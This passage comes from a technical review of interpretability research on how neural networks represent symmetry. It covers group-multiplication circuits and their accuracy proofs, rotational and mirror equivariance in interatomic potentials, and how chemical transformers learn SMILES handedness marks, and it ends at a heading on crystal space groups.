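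Stander and colleagues tested the coset account causally by altering the networks and checking whether the results matched it. Flipping the signs of both lookup tables should not hurt performance, because a difference of zero stays zero, but flipping only one should ruin it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because each neuron would then detect negative differences as well. The results matched all of these predictions.

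Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks trained on C53, the cyclic group of 53 elements. Because 53 is prime, the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on C53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the signs of the table for a | 0% | 0% |
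| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups. The absolute-value change had seemed especially important because it also cut the loss on S5 from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³, a drop that Stander and colleagues thought the irrep account could not explain.

Wu and colleagues give a simpler reason. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. In the S3 example, each place's number is added once and subtracted once over any candidate's three placements, so the differences sum to zero. Plain ReLU neurons would produce exactly half of each total penalty in the table, so the extra neurons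 for negative differences are unnecessary.

Although a failed prediction would have been strong evidence against the coset account, the successful predictions provide little support for it because they also hold in networks that have no cosets to use.

### An account that contains both

Wu and colleagues noticed that the irrep matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. In S3 these are the three corners of the triangle. For the standard irrep of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Let u and w be two vectors from the set, and let p be a fixed direction. The neuron for u and w computes

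ReLU(u·ρ(a)p − p·ρ(b)w),

and its contribution to the score of c has the weight −u·ρ(c)w. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of u and w, and all of them share the same p.

This is the coset algorithm from the S3 example, but the numbers assigned to the places are no longer arbitrary. They are the positions of the triangle's corners along the direction p, which for a suitable p are 1, 0 and −1, up to scale. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 would also distinguish the three places, but they contain a constant part, which belongs to the trivial irrep. The coset account could not explain why trained networks leave that part out.

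Each lookup table is constant on cosets because many permutations move w to the same vector. It contains a single irrep because it consists of entries of ρ. Wu and colleagues prove that any table with both properties must have this form. Chughtai's team and Stander's had each found one of these properties, but neither had explained how the neurons combine. In this circuit, they combine without any multiplication of two matrices.

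The account also explains an unexpected result from the earlier experiments. S5 has two four-dimensional irreps, the standard one and its product with parity. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn both equally often, but across 50 seeds they learned the standard one much more often. The smallest set of vectors that the standard irrep permutes has 5 members, compared with 10 for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons instead of 100. The six-dimensional irrep needs a set of 20, and therefore 400 neurons. None of the 50 networks learned it, and each had only 128 neurons, too few for a complete circuit.

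Finally, the circuit is equivariant in both inputs. Its score for c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is the right answer. Multiplying a or b by another group element therefore only rearranges the scores. The architecture does not enforce this, and trained networks satisfy it only approximately.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. Wu and colleagues made this into a test. They wrote a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and a description of its circuit and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must hold even if the description is false, so a bad description can only lower it. The verifier works in four steps:

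1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Use the differences between the two networks' weights to limit how far their scores can differ.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The second step takes little compute because the idealised circuit is equivariant. Its score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair, and a single run of the network gives the margin for all 14,400. With m neurons and a group of size |G|, a brute-force check takes time proportional to m|G|³, while the verifier takes time proportional to m|G|². The verifier ran in 0.61 seconds, not counting the work of finding the description, compared with 2.01 seconds for brute force.

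Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and their accuracy, measured by brute force, averaged 100 percent. The verifier guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, and its lower bound on accuracy averaged 51.0 percent. The bound was near 100 percent for about half of the networks and exactly 0 for most of the others. A similar verifier based on the coset account gave a bound of 0 for every network.

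Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 38 in which the direction p varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The bound averaged 82.3 percent across the other 62. Networks in which p varied also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution.

All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had the properties that Chughtai's team and Stander's team had reported. Those properties are therefore not enough to establish how a network works. The attempted proof revealed this, but the interventions had not.

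A bound near 100 percent is strong evidence that the description matches the weights closely, though not that it is the only good way to describe them. A bound of 0 is much weaker evidence against a description, because the verifier's estimate may only have been too conservative at some step. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset account, which leaves many weights unspecified, so the verifier has to use the worst case for each of them.

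### Two groups with the same character table

Much of the evidence in the dispute consisted of correlations with characters, which cannot distinguish the two accounts. To control for characters, Brook Stefanou (2026), in a first interpretability project, trained the same small transformer on two different groups of order 104 that have identical character tables.

The dihedral group of symmetries of a 52-sided polygon consists of 52 rotations and 52 reflections. The dicyclic group of the same size also has 52 rotations, but applying any of its other 52 elements twice gives a half turn instead of the identity. The two groups have the same character table despite this difference.

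| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Irreps of dimension 1 and 2 | 4 and 25 | 4 and 25 |
| Subgroups with two elements | 53 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional irreps of real type | 25 | 12 |
| Two-dimensional irreps of quaternionic type | 0 | 13 |

An irrep of real type can be written with real matrices, but one of quaternionic type cannot, even though its character is real. A network with real weights therefore needs at least four dimensions to represent a quaternionic irrep.

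Before comparing the groups, Stefanou tried the measurements on C113, where the answer was already known. Three irreps, counting each complex pair as one, held 94 percent of the squared norm of the network's input table. Removing any of them raised the test loss by 9 to 17, while removing any other raised it by at most 0.05. Although the network relied on these three irreps, the textbook formula explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the scores, when Stefanou had expected more than 90. The network was still adding the numbers, because 98 percent of the variance depended only on a + b and c. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, an earlier write-up of the project, attributes most of the variance that the formula missed to other terms built from the same three irreps.

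#### Learning speed

The clearest difference between the two groups was how hard they were to learn. Of the 138 networks trained on each group, 129 learned to generalise on the dihedral group, after an average of about 22,000 passes through the training data. For the dicyclic group, 112 did so, after an average of about 40,000 passes, and 17 of the 26 that failed only memorised the training data. The quaternionic irreps formed last in most dicyclic runs.

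Neither account predicts this difference, since both describe a finished circuit and not its training. The difference may also depend on the size of the network. When Stefanou made the network four times wider, the two groups took about equally long, though this test used only four seeds per group.

#### Cosets

For the coset test, Stefanou used the 105 seeds for which the networks generalised on both groups. He used a probe to predict from the activations which coset of a subgroup contained ab, and compared its accuracy with that of a reference built only from the four or five irreps the network mainly used. On average the probe did no better than the reference for either group, so the activations held no detectable coset information beyond what those irreps supplied. A simpler network with one hidden layer gave a similar result, although the probe's average advantage over the reference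 was 0.019 for the dihedral group, with an uncertainty range that barely included zero.

This is weaker evidence against cosets than it may appear, because if Wu and colleagues are right, the irreps contain the coset information. Subtracting what the irreps explain should then leave nothing, even in a network that works by intersecting cosets.

The test also covered only normal subgroups, for which the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. The dihedral group has seven of these, apart from the identity alone and the whole group. Five contain only rotations, and the other two each contain half of the reflections. The test left out the 52 subgroups made up of the identity and one reflection, because they are not normal. But these are the main difference between the two groups' subgroups, and Stander's circuits for S5 relied mostly on non-normal subgroups.

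#### The matrix-versus-trace gap

Stefanou's other test measured how much better the full matrices ρ(abc⁻¹) predict the network's scores than their traces do. On C113 this gap was exactly zero, as expected for one-dimensional irreps. Over the 105 seeds, the gap averaged 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group (p = 0.0019), and the dihedral gap was larger on 70 of them.

Stefanou had expected a difference in the opposite direction and has no explanation for this result. The existence of a gap doesn't favour either account, because any network that generalises on these groups must use more than traces, which cannot distinguish all the elements. The difference in size is also fragile. It remains statistically significant after removing the five dihedral networks with the largest gaps, but not after removing ten. The earlier write-up, with 27 usable seeds, reported no significant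 difference (0.074 against 0.055, p = 0.25) and described this as a real null result, not a shortage of data. On the simpler network, the difference was in the same direction (0.021 against 0.012).

Both measurements show what an observer can read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. One way to test this would be to remove everything except the coset information and see whether the network still works. That was impossible in these networks because the directions that distinguish the cosets fill all 64 dimensions of the activations. In a network four times wider, they would take up 96 of 256 dimensions, so the experiment could be done there. Stefanou also acknowledges that a single pair of groups can't show whether the difference between real and quaternionic irreps matters in general.

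### Why training produces irreps

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, every neuron ends training with a single nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate, with probability 1 over the random starting weights.

A neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. Each is a function on the group, so it splits into parts that belong to different irreps, and a matrix of coefficients describes each part. Write A_ρ, B_ρ and C_ρ for the matrices belonging to a, b and the output. Training then increases the quantity

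Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(C_ρ* B_ρ A_ρ),

where d_ρ is the dimension of ρ, the star stands for the conjugate transpose, and the sum leaves out the trivial irrep. Each irrep's part grows in proportion to the product of its parts in the other two sets of weights, so a small lead reinforces itself. Because the total size of the weights is fixed, the other irreps shrink. He and colleagues show that every resting point with more than one irrep is unstable or attracts only a negligible set of starting weights.

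They also prove that the surviving matrices have rank one and that C_ρ is proportional to B_ρA_ρ. The theory thus explains two patterns that Wu and colleagues had already observed independently in their ReLU networks.

The theory relies on fairly strong assumptions. Neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, which simplifies the analysis because the square of L(a) + R(b) contains the product L(a)R(b). The network trains on the complete multiplication table, so the theory can't address grokking. The weights stay at a fixed length during the first stage of training, and only a common scale factor grows in the second. The convergence theorem applies to an approximate loss, valid when the scores are small, and He and colleagues show that the approximation stays close to real training only for a limited time.

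For commutative groups in which no nontrivial irrep is its own conjugate, they also prove that a sufficiently wide network gives the right answers. Up to a constant, its scores are proportional to 2 for the correct product and 1 for each input combined with itself. When such a network adds 3 and 5 modulo 15, 8 gets the highest score, but 6 and 10 each get half as much because squaring the sum also produces L(a)² and R(b)². For noncommutative groups, correct answers have only been found experimentally. The theorem shows what each neuron learns, but not that the neurons fit together, which is where many of the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain went wrong.

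The rank-one result also seems to fail for quaternionic irreps. In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the matrices for these irreps have rank four in real coordinates, compared with rank one for real irreps. A short argument supports this finding for two-dimensional quaternionic irreps. The coefficient matrix of any real-valued function is then a quaternion written as a two-by-two complex matrix, and every nonzero quaternion has an inverse, so the matrix has rank two if it is nonzero. Thirteen irreps of Stefanou's dicyclic group are of this kind.

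The theory does help explain why the choice of irreps varies between seeds. In a simplified version of the commutative case, He and colleagues prove that the irrep with the largest share of a neuron's starting weights always comes to dominate that neuron. Stefanou had earlier observed something similar in the C113 network, where one of the three irreps the network eventually used already stood out about 15,000 passes before generalisation began.

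The evidence is less clear on which irreps have the advantage. In a wide network studied by He and colleagues, neurons more often learned higher-dimensional irreps, which start with a larger share of the random weights. Chughtai and colleagues' networks tended to learn lower-dimensional ones. Those networks were narrow and trained with a penalty on large weights, so the limited number of neurons may have mattered more than the starting weights.

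### What the multiplication table could not decide

The multiplication table is a ground truth for the network's outputs but not for its circuit, because any correct algorithm reproduces the same table.

Knowing the group made the explanations easier to refute. Researchers could search every subgroup, prove that an idealised circuit was correct, and repeat an experiment on a group of prime order, where one of the accounts had to be false. This last check takes little effort, and it showed that a set of careful interventions could barely distinguish the accounts. The known symmetry also made the proofs of accuracy short enough to be useful.

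The evidence now favours the combined account for the roughly half of S5 networks with high bounds, and leaves little reason to think that these networks literally multiply matrices. The other networks are just as accurate, but no account of them yet has a comparable guarantee. The evidence is even weaker for groups other than the permutation groups. Stefanou's comparison would be more decisive if it used a wider network, included the reflection subgroups, and tested whether the neurons have the form that Wu and colleagues describe.

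## Rotations and mirror images inside molecular models

A machine-learning interatomic potential is a network that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and predicts their energy, the force on each atom and sometimes the stress in the material. It replaces much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. These networks are much larger than the ones that multiply group elements, and O(3) has infinitely many members, so nobody can check every input. But the symmetry is just as exact, and mathematicians have a complete list of the irreps of O(3).

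Each irrep of O(3) has an angular order λ = 0, 1, 2, … and 2λ + 1 components. Higher orders describe finer variation with direction. Every order has a proper and a pseudo version. The two transform identically under rotation but with opposite signs under inversion, which moves every atom to the opposite side of the origin.

| Irrep | Components | Effect of inversion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0, proper (scalar) | 1 | None | Energy |
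| Order 0, pseudo (pseudoscalar) | 1 | Flips the sign | Handedness |
| Order 1, proper (vector) | 3 | Flips the sign | Force |
| Order 1, pseudo (pseudovector) | 3 | None | Cross product of two vectors |
| Order 2, proper | 5 | None | Direction-dependent part of the stress |

### Building the symmetry in or learning it

MACE, a potential with built-in equivariance, labels every internal feature with an irrep and allows only operations that respect the labels. It can mix features with the same label, as Schur's lemma permits, and it can multiply features. The product of features of orders l₁ and l₂ contains every order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂, and a fixed set of coefficients separates them. These restrictions guarantee the symmetry, but the compute needed for a straightforward implementation grows with the sixth power of the highest order. Designers therefore rarely include internal features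 above order 4, and reach higher orders by multiplying lower ones.

Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, measured how this truncation affects predictions. They fitted each model to one 64-atom gold crystal with slightly displaced atoms and tested it on 99 others. The target was part of the electrons' energy matrix, with components up to order 6. MACE predicted the components up to its own highest internal order. It could also fit components that it reached only through products, but its predictions of these for new structures were often no better than predicting zero.

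This follows from symmetry. An atom's surroundings in undisturbed gold have octahedral symmetry, which forces every feature of order 1, 2 or 3 to be zero, just as the symmetry of the letter H rules out an arrow. Multiplying these features together can't recover the information at order 4, because the products are also zero. Displacing the atoms slightly makes the features tiny instead of zero, so the model has to magnify them enormously.

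The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) receives the distance and direction from each atom to its neighbours. Each of these links is called an edge. PET then combines the edges around an atom using attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from several items. It has no irrep labels and has to learn the symmetry from training on each structure in random orientations.

Studying what training does to symmetry requires a model like PET, whose architecture doesn't fix how its features transform. Any change in PET's irreps between the untrained and the trained network must come from training. MACE's design fixes how every feature transforms, so a random network has the same irreps in the same places as a trained one, and finding a vector there confirms only that the code works.

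### What PET's layers contain

Domina and colleagues studied two networks, PET and one that classifies particle tracks. They trained PET for 2,000 passes through a varied collection of molecules and materials. PET predicted the forces and stress directly. Most potentials instead calculate them as derivatives of the energy, which makes them transform correctly whenever the energy is invariant. That would have hidden what PET had learned about vectors.

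On test structures, the median ratio of equivariance error to prediction error was 10 percent for the energy, 31 percent for the forces and 26 percent for the stress. The squares of independent errors add, so the 31 percent ratio for the forces means that asymmetry causes about a tenth of their squared error.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, applied a stricter standard, scoring 64 pretrained potentials on properties that the true energy must have exactly. To test rotation, they randomly rotated a small cluster of atoms and converted the deviation d from perfect symmetry into a score, exp(−d/s), where s is a fixed tolerance. Models with built-in symmetry passed, while PET and two other potentials, ORB and AllScaip, scored close to zero. A deviation of five times the tolerance gives a score below 0.01, so a score near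 zero does not mean that the asymmetry is large compared with the model's other errors.

Hänseroth and Dreßler tested mirror symmetry separately, using a crystal with two perpendicular mirror planes. The crystal's half-turn symmetry forces two components of its stress to be zero, but only the mirrors force a third to be zero. A model that gets the first two right and the third wrong has learned rotations but not reflections. Some models passed this test without built-in mirror symmetry, and others failed.

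Domina and colleagues used the character projection to follow the irreps through PET's layers.

| Place in the network | Irreps |
|---|---|
| Geometric inputs | Scalars and vectors only, throughout training |
| First edge features | Higher proper orders appear, but no pseudo irreps |
| After attention | Pseudo irreps appear but stay weak, and are strongest in the edge features |
| Combined features of all layers | Mostly scalars, with pseudo irreps and orders above 2 suppressed |
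| Last layer before the readout | Low orders at first, then a richer mixture |
| Outputs | Mostly the irreps that the target requires |

No pseudo irreps appear before attention, exactly as predicted for layers that handle one edge at a time. This is good evidence that the measurement works as intended.

Before training, PET's outputs are mostly scalar. The force output stays mostly scalar for about 20 epochs, even though forces should be vectors. It then abruptly becomes mostly vector, with a jump in higher orders and pseudo irreps, and the non-scalar part of the energy falls almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appears only at about epoch 200. Since the untrained network's energy output is already mostly scalar, that property is weak evidence of learned invariance, and the later drop in the non-scalar part is better evidence.

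### Where the remaining asymmetry comes from

The last layer of the trained network still contains many irreps that the outputs do not need, so the readout has to filter them out. Domina and colleagues tested whether a better filter existed. They left the rest of the network unchanged and solved for the readout weights that minimise

(squared prediction error, averaged over orientations) + γ × (squared equivariance error),

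where γ sets how much the symmetry counts. The readout is linear, so this problem has an exact solution that takes one pass through the training data. For the scalar part of the stress, the correction halved the equivariance error and raised the prediction error by less than 1 percent. PET had begun to learn the stress late, and its readout had apparently not finished adapting. The other outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that ordinary training had already found nearly the best linear filter for them.

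Abbott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger PET models that predict chemical shielding, which is how much a molecule's electrons screen each nucleus from a magnetic field. For carbon, the same correction lowered the equivariance error by only 2 to 11 percent. Giving each irrep its own nonlinear layers before the readout lowered it by 13 to 25 percent in the two largest models, compared with 7 to 13 percent variation between random seeds.

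Abbott and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds. The equivariance error fell with the square root of the number of networks, as it should if each network breaks the symmetry independently. Averaging barely helped when the networks shared everything except their final layers, but clearly helped again when they shared only the first of two main blocks. The remaining asymmetry must therefore arise mostly in the shared features, before the final layers. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed which parts the networks shared and observed the effect.

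Asymmetry can also be a symptom of another problem, such as too little relevant training data. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict infrared and Raman spectra, which record how molecules vibrate, and examined the worst predictions. In 105 of 126 poor Raman spectra, the strong peak furthest from the correct value was among the three that changed most when the molecule was rotated, compared with 57 expected by chance. But averaging the predictions over 24 orientations, which removes most of the asymmetry, noticeably improved the spectrum of only one molecule. The network had probably seen too few similar molecules, which made its predictions both wrong and dependent on orientation.

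### A target that depends on handedness

Because pseudoscalars were nearly absent, Domina and colleagues tested whether PET can produce them at all by training it to predict a pure pseudoscalar. The target was a sum of triple products a·(b × c) over the atoms of bromochlorofluoromethane, a small molecule that differs from its mirror image. The triple product of three vectors is the volume of the box they span, with a sign that depends on their handedness. Inversion reverses all three vectors, so it multiplies the triple product by (−1)³ = −1. The dataset contained 1,000 slightly distorted copies of the molecule in different orientations.

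For about 120 epochs the test error hardly changed, and only proper irreps were active. Then pseudo irreps appeared throughout the network after the first edge features, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell steeply. Unlike in grokking, the training and validation errors fell together.

Part of this coincidence is unavoidable because a linear readout cannot create an irrep, so the output could not improve until the last layer contained pseudoscalars. Two of the experiment's findings do not follow from the mathematics. The pseudo irreps also appeared in the earlier, shared features, although the nonlinear final layers might have produced the pseudoscalar from other irreps. Learning was also slow, even though the target is a simple formula in the inputs.

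Domina and colleagues suggest that the pseudo irreps start out so weak that they receive almost no training signal, then grow quickly once they pass a threshold. This resembles the theorem by He and colleagues for group multiplication, in which each irrep grows in proportion to the product of its parts in the other weights. Nobody has derived an equivalent theorem for PET, and the activity heatmaps show only that the two events happened together.

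### A target of order 8

The second experiment changed the network's inputs. The target came from the electron density of organic molecules, which can be expanded around each atom in spherical harmonics, functions that describe variation over a sphere at each angular order. Domina and colleagues kept only the order-8 components. The standard PET did not learn them in 2,000 epochs and drifted towards predicting zero.

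They then replaced the distances and directions in the input with spherical harmonics of each edge, up to a chosen order, and left the rest of the architecture unchanged.

| Highest order in the inputs | Result on the order-8 target |
|---|---|
| 1 (approximately the standard PET) | Failed |
| 2 | Failed |
| 4 | Learned |
| 8 | Learned |

The multiplication rule for angular orders plausibly explains the failure. Two features of order 4 can combine into order 8 in one multiplication, but reaching order 8 from lower orders takes four features of order 2 or eight vectors. A nonlinear network could form such products in principle, so the failure comes from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent. In the two successful networks, order 8 was visible in the activations from the start of training.

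This is the clearest case among the PET results in which looking at the activations led to a successful prediction. The character projection had shown that high orders were scarce, Domina and colleagues inferred that this scarcity would prevent learning, and supplying higher orders fixed the failure. The experiment directly manipulated the proposed cause. It supports the character projection as a diagnostic tool. It does not test SAEs, probes or circuit explanations, because nobody applied them to PET in these studies.

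The result may be specific to targets of a single high order. Abbott and colleagues found that spherical-harmonic inputs made little difference when the target contained all orders from 0 upwards. Perhaps learning the low orders first helps a network to build the higher ones. But these targets may also have been easier, since none went beyond order 6.

### Similar outputs from different activations

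*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* followed three other networks that learn rotation from data, each with a different task:

- EScAIP predicts the forces on atoms in small molecules.
- Proteína generates protein backbones by gradually turning random noise into a structure.
- VoxMol removes noise from three-dimensional grids that show where a molecule's atoms are.

All three models became nearly equivariant within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. The share of the loss caused by asymmetry fell to about 0.1 percent in EScAIP and from about 80 percent to 2 percent in VoxMol. EScAIP reached its low point a quarter of the way through its first pass over 950,000 examples. With 500 examples, shown one at a time, it did so in its fourth pass. The number of training steps therefore mattered more than the number of different molecules.

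The paper attributes this speed to the shape of the loss. A loss tends to be harder to minimise when its condition number, the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature, is larger. Early in training, the part of the loss due to asymmetry had a condition number about 1,000 times smaller than that of the rest in EScAIP, 100 times smaller in Proteína and 10 times smaller in VoxMol.

The share due to asymmetry then rose again as the networks became more accurate. It reached 0.3 percent in EScAIP and 5 to 10 percent in VoxMol. In Proteína it varied with the stage of generation, peaking at about 6 percent when the structure was nearly complete. Some of the early success may reflect crude predictions, since a network that still outputs values close to zero has little asymmetry to measure. The low values late in training are more convincing evidence of learned symmetry.

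Despite their similar outputs, the three networks differ greatly inside. EScAIP's hidden features are exactly invariant by design, because it computes them only from quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. The symmetry can break only in the final step, which calculates each component of the force as

F_x = Σ e_x (w_x·h), F_y = Σ e_y (w_y·h), F_z = Σ e_z (w_z·h).

The sum runs over an atom's edges, e is the edge vector, h is the list of invariant features, and w_x, w_y and w_z are learned weights. If the three sets of weights are equal, each edge vector is multiplied by a single invariant number, so the force rotates correctly. The force does not rotate correctly if the weights differ and the features vary enough to reveal the difference. During training, the size of the differences between the weights had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the equivariance error.

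EScAIP's design therefore determines exactly where the trained network breaks a symmetry, which is an unusual kind of known answer. Researchers could test a method for locating symmetry breaking by checking whether it identifies this step.

The evidence on Proteína is weaker. The paper argues that the model's last hidden features must be approximately equivariant because a linear readout turns them into an approximately equivariant output. That does not follow, because a readout can discard components that transform wrongly. PET's last layer contains many such components, yet its outputs are nearly equivariant.

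For VoxMol, the paper rotated the activations for a molecule and compared them with the activations for the rotated molecule. The median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as between different molecules. When the activations were not rotated, the similarity was 0.64 between two orientations of one molecule and 0.58 between different molecules. VoxMol's activations are therefore far from invariant, and they do not simply rotate with the input. They could still follow a more complicated rule that mixes the activation channels, which this comparison would not detect.

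### Handedness in written molecules

Many chemical models take text as input instead of coordinates. The usual notation is SMILES, in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches and matching digits close rings. A SMILES string contains no positions, so rotating the molecule does not change the string. The two transformations that matter are rewriting the string for the same molecule, by starting from a different atom or following the branches in a different order, and replacing the molecule with its mirror image.

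A carbon atom with four different neighbours can have two mirror-image arrangements, and SMILES distinguishes them with the marks @ and @@. Seen from the neighbour that comes first in the string, the other three run anticlockwise for @ and clockwise for @@, in the order in which the string lists them. The mark therefore describes the listing as well as the molecule. L-alanine, one of the amino acids in proteins, has these two spellings:

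| SMILES | Neighbours of the central carbon, in order | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | Methyl carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, acid carbon | @ |
| `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` | Nitrogen, hydrogen, methyl carbon, acid carbon | @@ |

The second listing swaps the nitrogen and the methyl carbon. One swap reverses the direction in which the neighbours run, so the mark has to change for the molecule to stay the same. A second swap would change it back. The mark depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd, the same parity that appeared in the circuits for S5. Changing the mark without reordering the neighbours gives `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`, which is D-alanine, the mirror image.

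This rule gives the exact answer for every spelling of every such carbon. It also suggests why the marks are hard to learn. A network that has computed the positions of all but two of the neighbours still has no information about the mark, because the last two could be in either order, and the two orders require opposite marks.

### When a transformer learns the rule

Yoshikai, Nemoto and colleagues (2023) first described the problem in detail in *Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures*. They trained transformers to translate a randomly ordered SMILES string into the molecule's canonical one, the standard spelling a program assigns to it. The networks quickly learned which groups of atoms were present. In some runs, however, the share of perfect translations stayed near 0.6 from about step 10,000 to step 70,000, then rose abruptly to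 almost 1, while in others it never recovered.

Most errors during the plateau were confusions between @ and @@, in both directions. Whether a run stalled depended much more on its initial weights than on the order of the training data. Making the handedness marks more common by leaving out half of the training molecules without them did not help. Moving the network's normalisation steps sped up all learning, but the handedness marks still lagged behind. The plateau also occurred when the input was InChI, a different chemical notation, so a quirk of SMILES input is unlikely to fully explain it.

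*From Syntax to Semantics* (Li, Yoshikai and colleagues, 2026) investigates the internal change behind the jump. The networks have an encoder, which compresses the input string into a single vector of 512 numbers, and a decoder, which writes the canonical string from that vector. The team trained three designs on more than 200 million molecules and saved checkpoints of one design every 500 steps around the jump.

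In all three designs, accuracy on the handedness marks plateaued and then jumped. In the design Li and colleagues studied most closely, the plateau lasted over 30,000 steps, with accuracy between 0.4 and 0.5, about what guessing between two marks would give. Accuracy on the marks for geometric isomers, which record the arrangement around a double bond, rose smoothly from the start. Li and colleagues relate the difficulty to the priority rules chemists use to name the two mirror-image forms, but the choice between @ and @@ depends only on the order of the neighbours, not on those rules.

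Several things changed in the encoder during the jump:

- Certain attention heads, the units that each carry out one attention operation, began to attend much more to the handedness marks. They were in the encoder's last two layers.
- The activations at these marks first shrank and then grew, and their direction changed more than usual. The activations at other symbols changed steadily.
- The 512-number vectors of molecules with handedness marks briefly changed their arrangement relative to one another, while those of other molecules did not.

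These observations are correlational. They show what else changed at the time of the jump, but not which change produced the new ability.

#### Exchanging encoders and decoders

A causal test paired the encoder from before the jump (step 39,000) with the decoder from after it (step 48,000), and vice versa. Each score is the percentage of molecules with handedness marks that a pairing translated perfectly, for short strings from two databases.

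| Encoder | Decoder | ZINC | PubChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 45.5 | 43.2 |
| Before | After | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| After | Before | 66.7 | 50.3 |
| After | After | 91.7 | 75.5 |

On ZINC, the later encoder alone raised the score by 21 points and the later decoder alone by 3, so the change in the encoder mattered more. But the two together raised it by 46 points, so nearly half of the improvement required both. Li and colleagues call the transition "encoder-centered", which fits their oldest design better. In that design, the later encoder alone raised the ZINC score from 47.7 to 80.3 percent, out of a possible 93.5. The evidence from PubChem is weaker. Parts from different training steps may also work poorly together for reasons unrelated to handedness.

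#### Removing attention heads

Li and colleagues then removed the three heads in the fully trained network whose attention to the handedness marks had changed most during the jump. As a control, they removed three random heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | ZINC | PubChem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93 | 98.37 |
| The three selected heads | 75.71 | 78.26 |
| Three random heads | 99.87 | 97.01 |
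| One selected head at a time | 98.75 to 99.93 | 95.92 to 98.10 |

Removing the selected heads caused errors that were almost entirely about handedness. Ignoring the marks @ and @@ would have made 98.6 percent of the wrong ZINC translations correct, and 82.5 percent of the wrong PubChem ones. The heads therefore contribute causally and quite specifically to translating handedness. They are only part of the circuit, since the network still translated about three quarters of the molecules perfectly without them. Removing one head at a time would have wrongly suggested that none of them mattered much, which is the redundant-pathway problem Barez and colleagues describe.

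The experiment mostly uses interpretability methods instead of testing them. It does provide a modest check on the practice of choosing important heads by how their attention changes. The ablation could have shown that the chosen heads were no more important than random ones, but it did not. However, a single random set is a fairly weak control, and no step of the analysis used the exact rule for the marks.

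The rule would allow a much stricter test of the claim that a direction in the encoder's activations represents the handedness of a particular carbon atom. Swapping two of the atom's neighbours in the string and also changing the mark leaves the molecule unchanged, so the value along that direction should stay the same. Changing only the mark reverses the atom's handedness, so the value should change sign. A probe or latent that only detects the symbol @ would fail the first part of the test, because it would respond differently to the two spellings of L-alanine.

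### Sparse autoencoders on chemical language models

Researchers have trained SAEs on several models that take SMILES as input, but mostly to find chemical concepts. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how well latents and single neurons detect 14 functional groups (small groups of atoms with characteristic chemistry). For nitrates, the best latent had an F1 of 1, against 0.056 for the best neuron. In one example, setting a latent to zero made the model's decoder output the molecule without its carbonyl group, so that latent had a causal effect. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) also judged its SAE by how well the latents detect substructures. These checks against known chemistry are useful, but they do not involve a symmetry.

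In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) came closest to a symmetry test. They trained SAEs on MolFormer, a transformer trained only on canonical SMILES, and rewrote the strings for 20,000 molecules in up to five other valid ways each. The latents changed substantially, and by more than they did for invalid strings, whereas a model that captured the notation perfectly would represent every valid spelling of a molecule in the same way.

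Many of the latents that changed most in the early layers tracked a symbol's position in the string. This is expected because rewriting a molecule can move every symbol, while the invalid strings contained only one, two or four errors. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether MolFormer represents an invalid string as closer in meaning to the original than a valid rewriting.

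This comparison also cannot show whether the SAE or the network broke the invariance, because Kenneth and colleagues compared latents but not the raw activations for the same pairs of strings. MolFormer was not trained on alternative spellings, so its activations may themselves differ between spellings, and the SAE may have represented them correctly.

None of these SAE experiments tested mirror images. MolFormer and SMI-TED (the model Cohen and colleagues studied) would be poor choices for such a test, because Li and colleagues report that the developers of both models removed the handedness marks from the training data. The translation networks of Li and colleagues would be better, because they demonstrably learned the marks and saw many spellings of each molecule. Checkpoints saved just before the jump also provide a control, since a latent for handedness should not yet exist in them.

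## Crystals as a test: wallpaper groups and space groups

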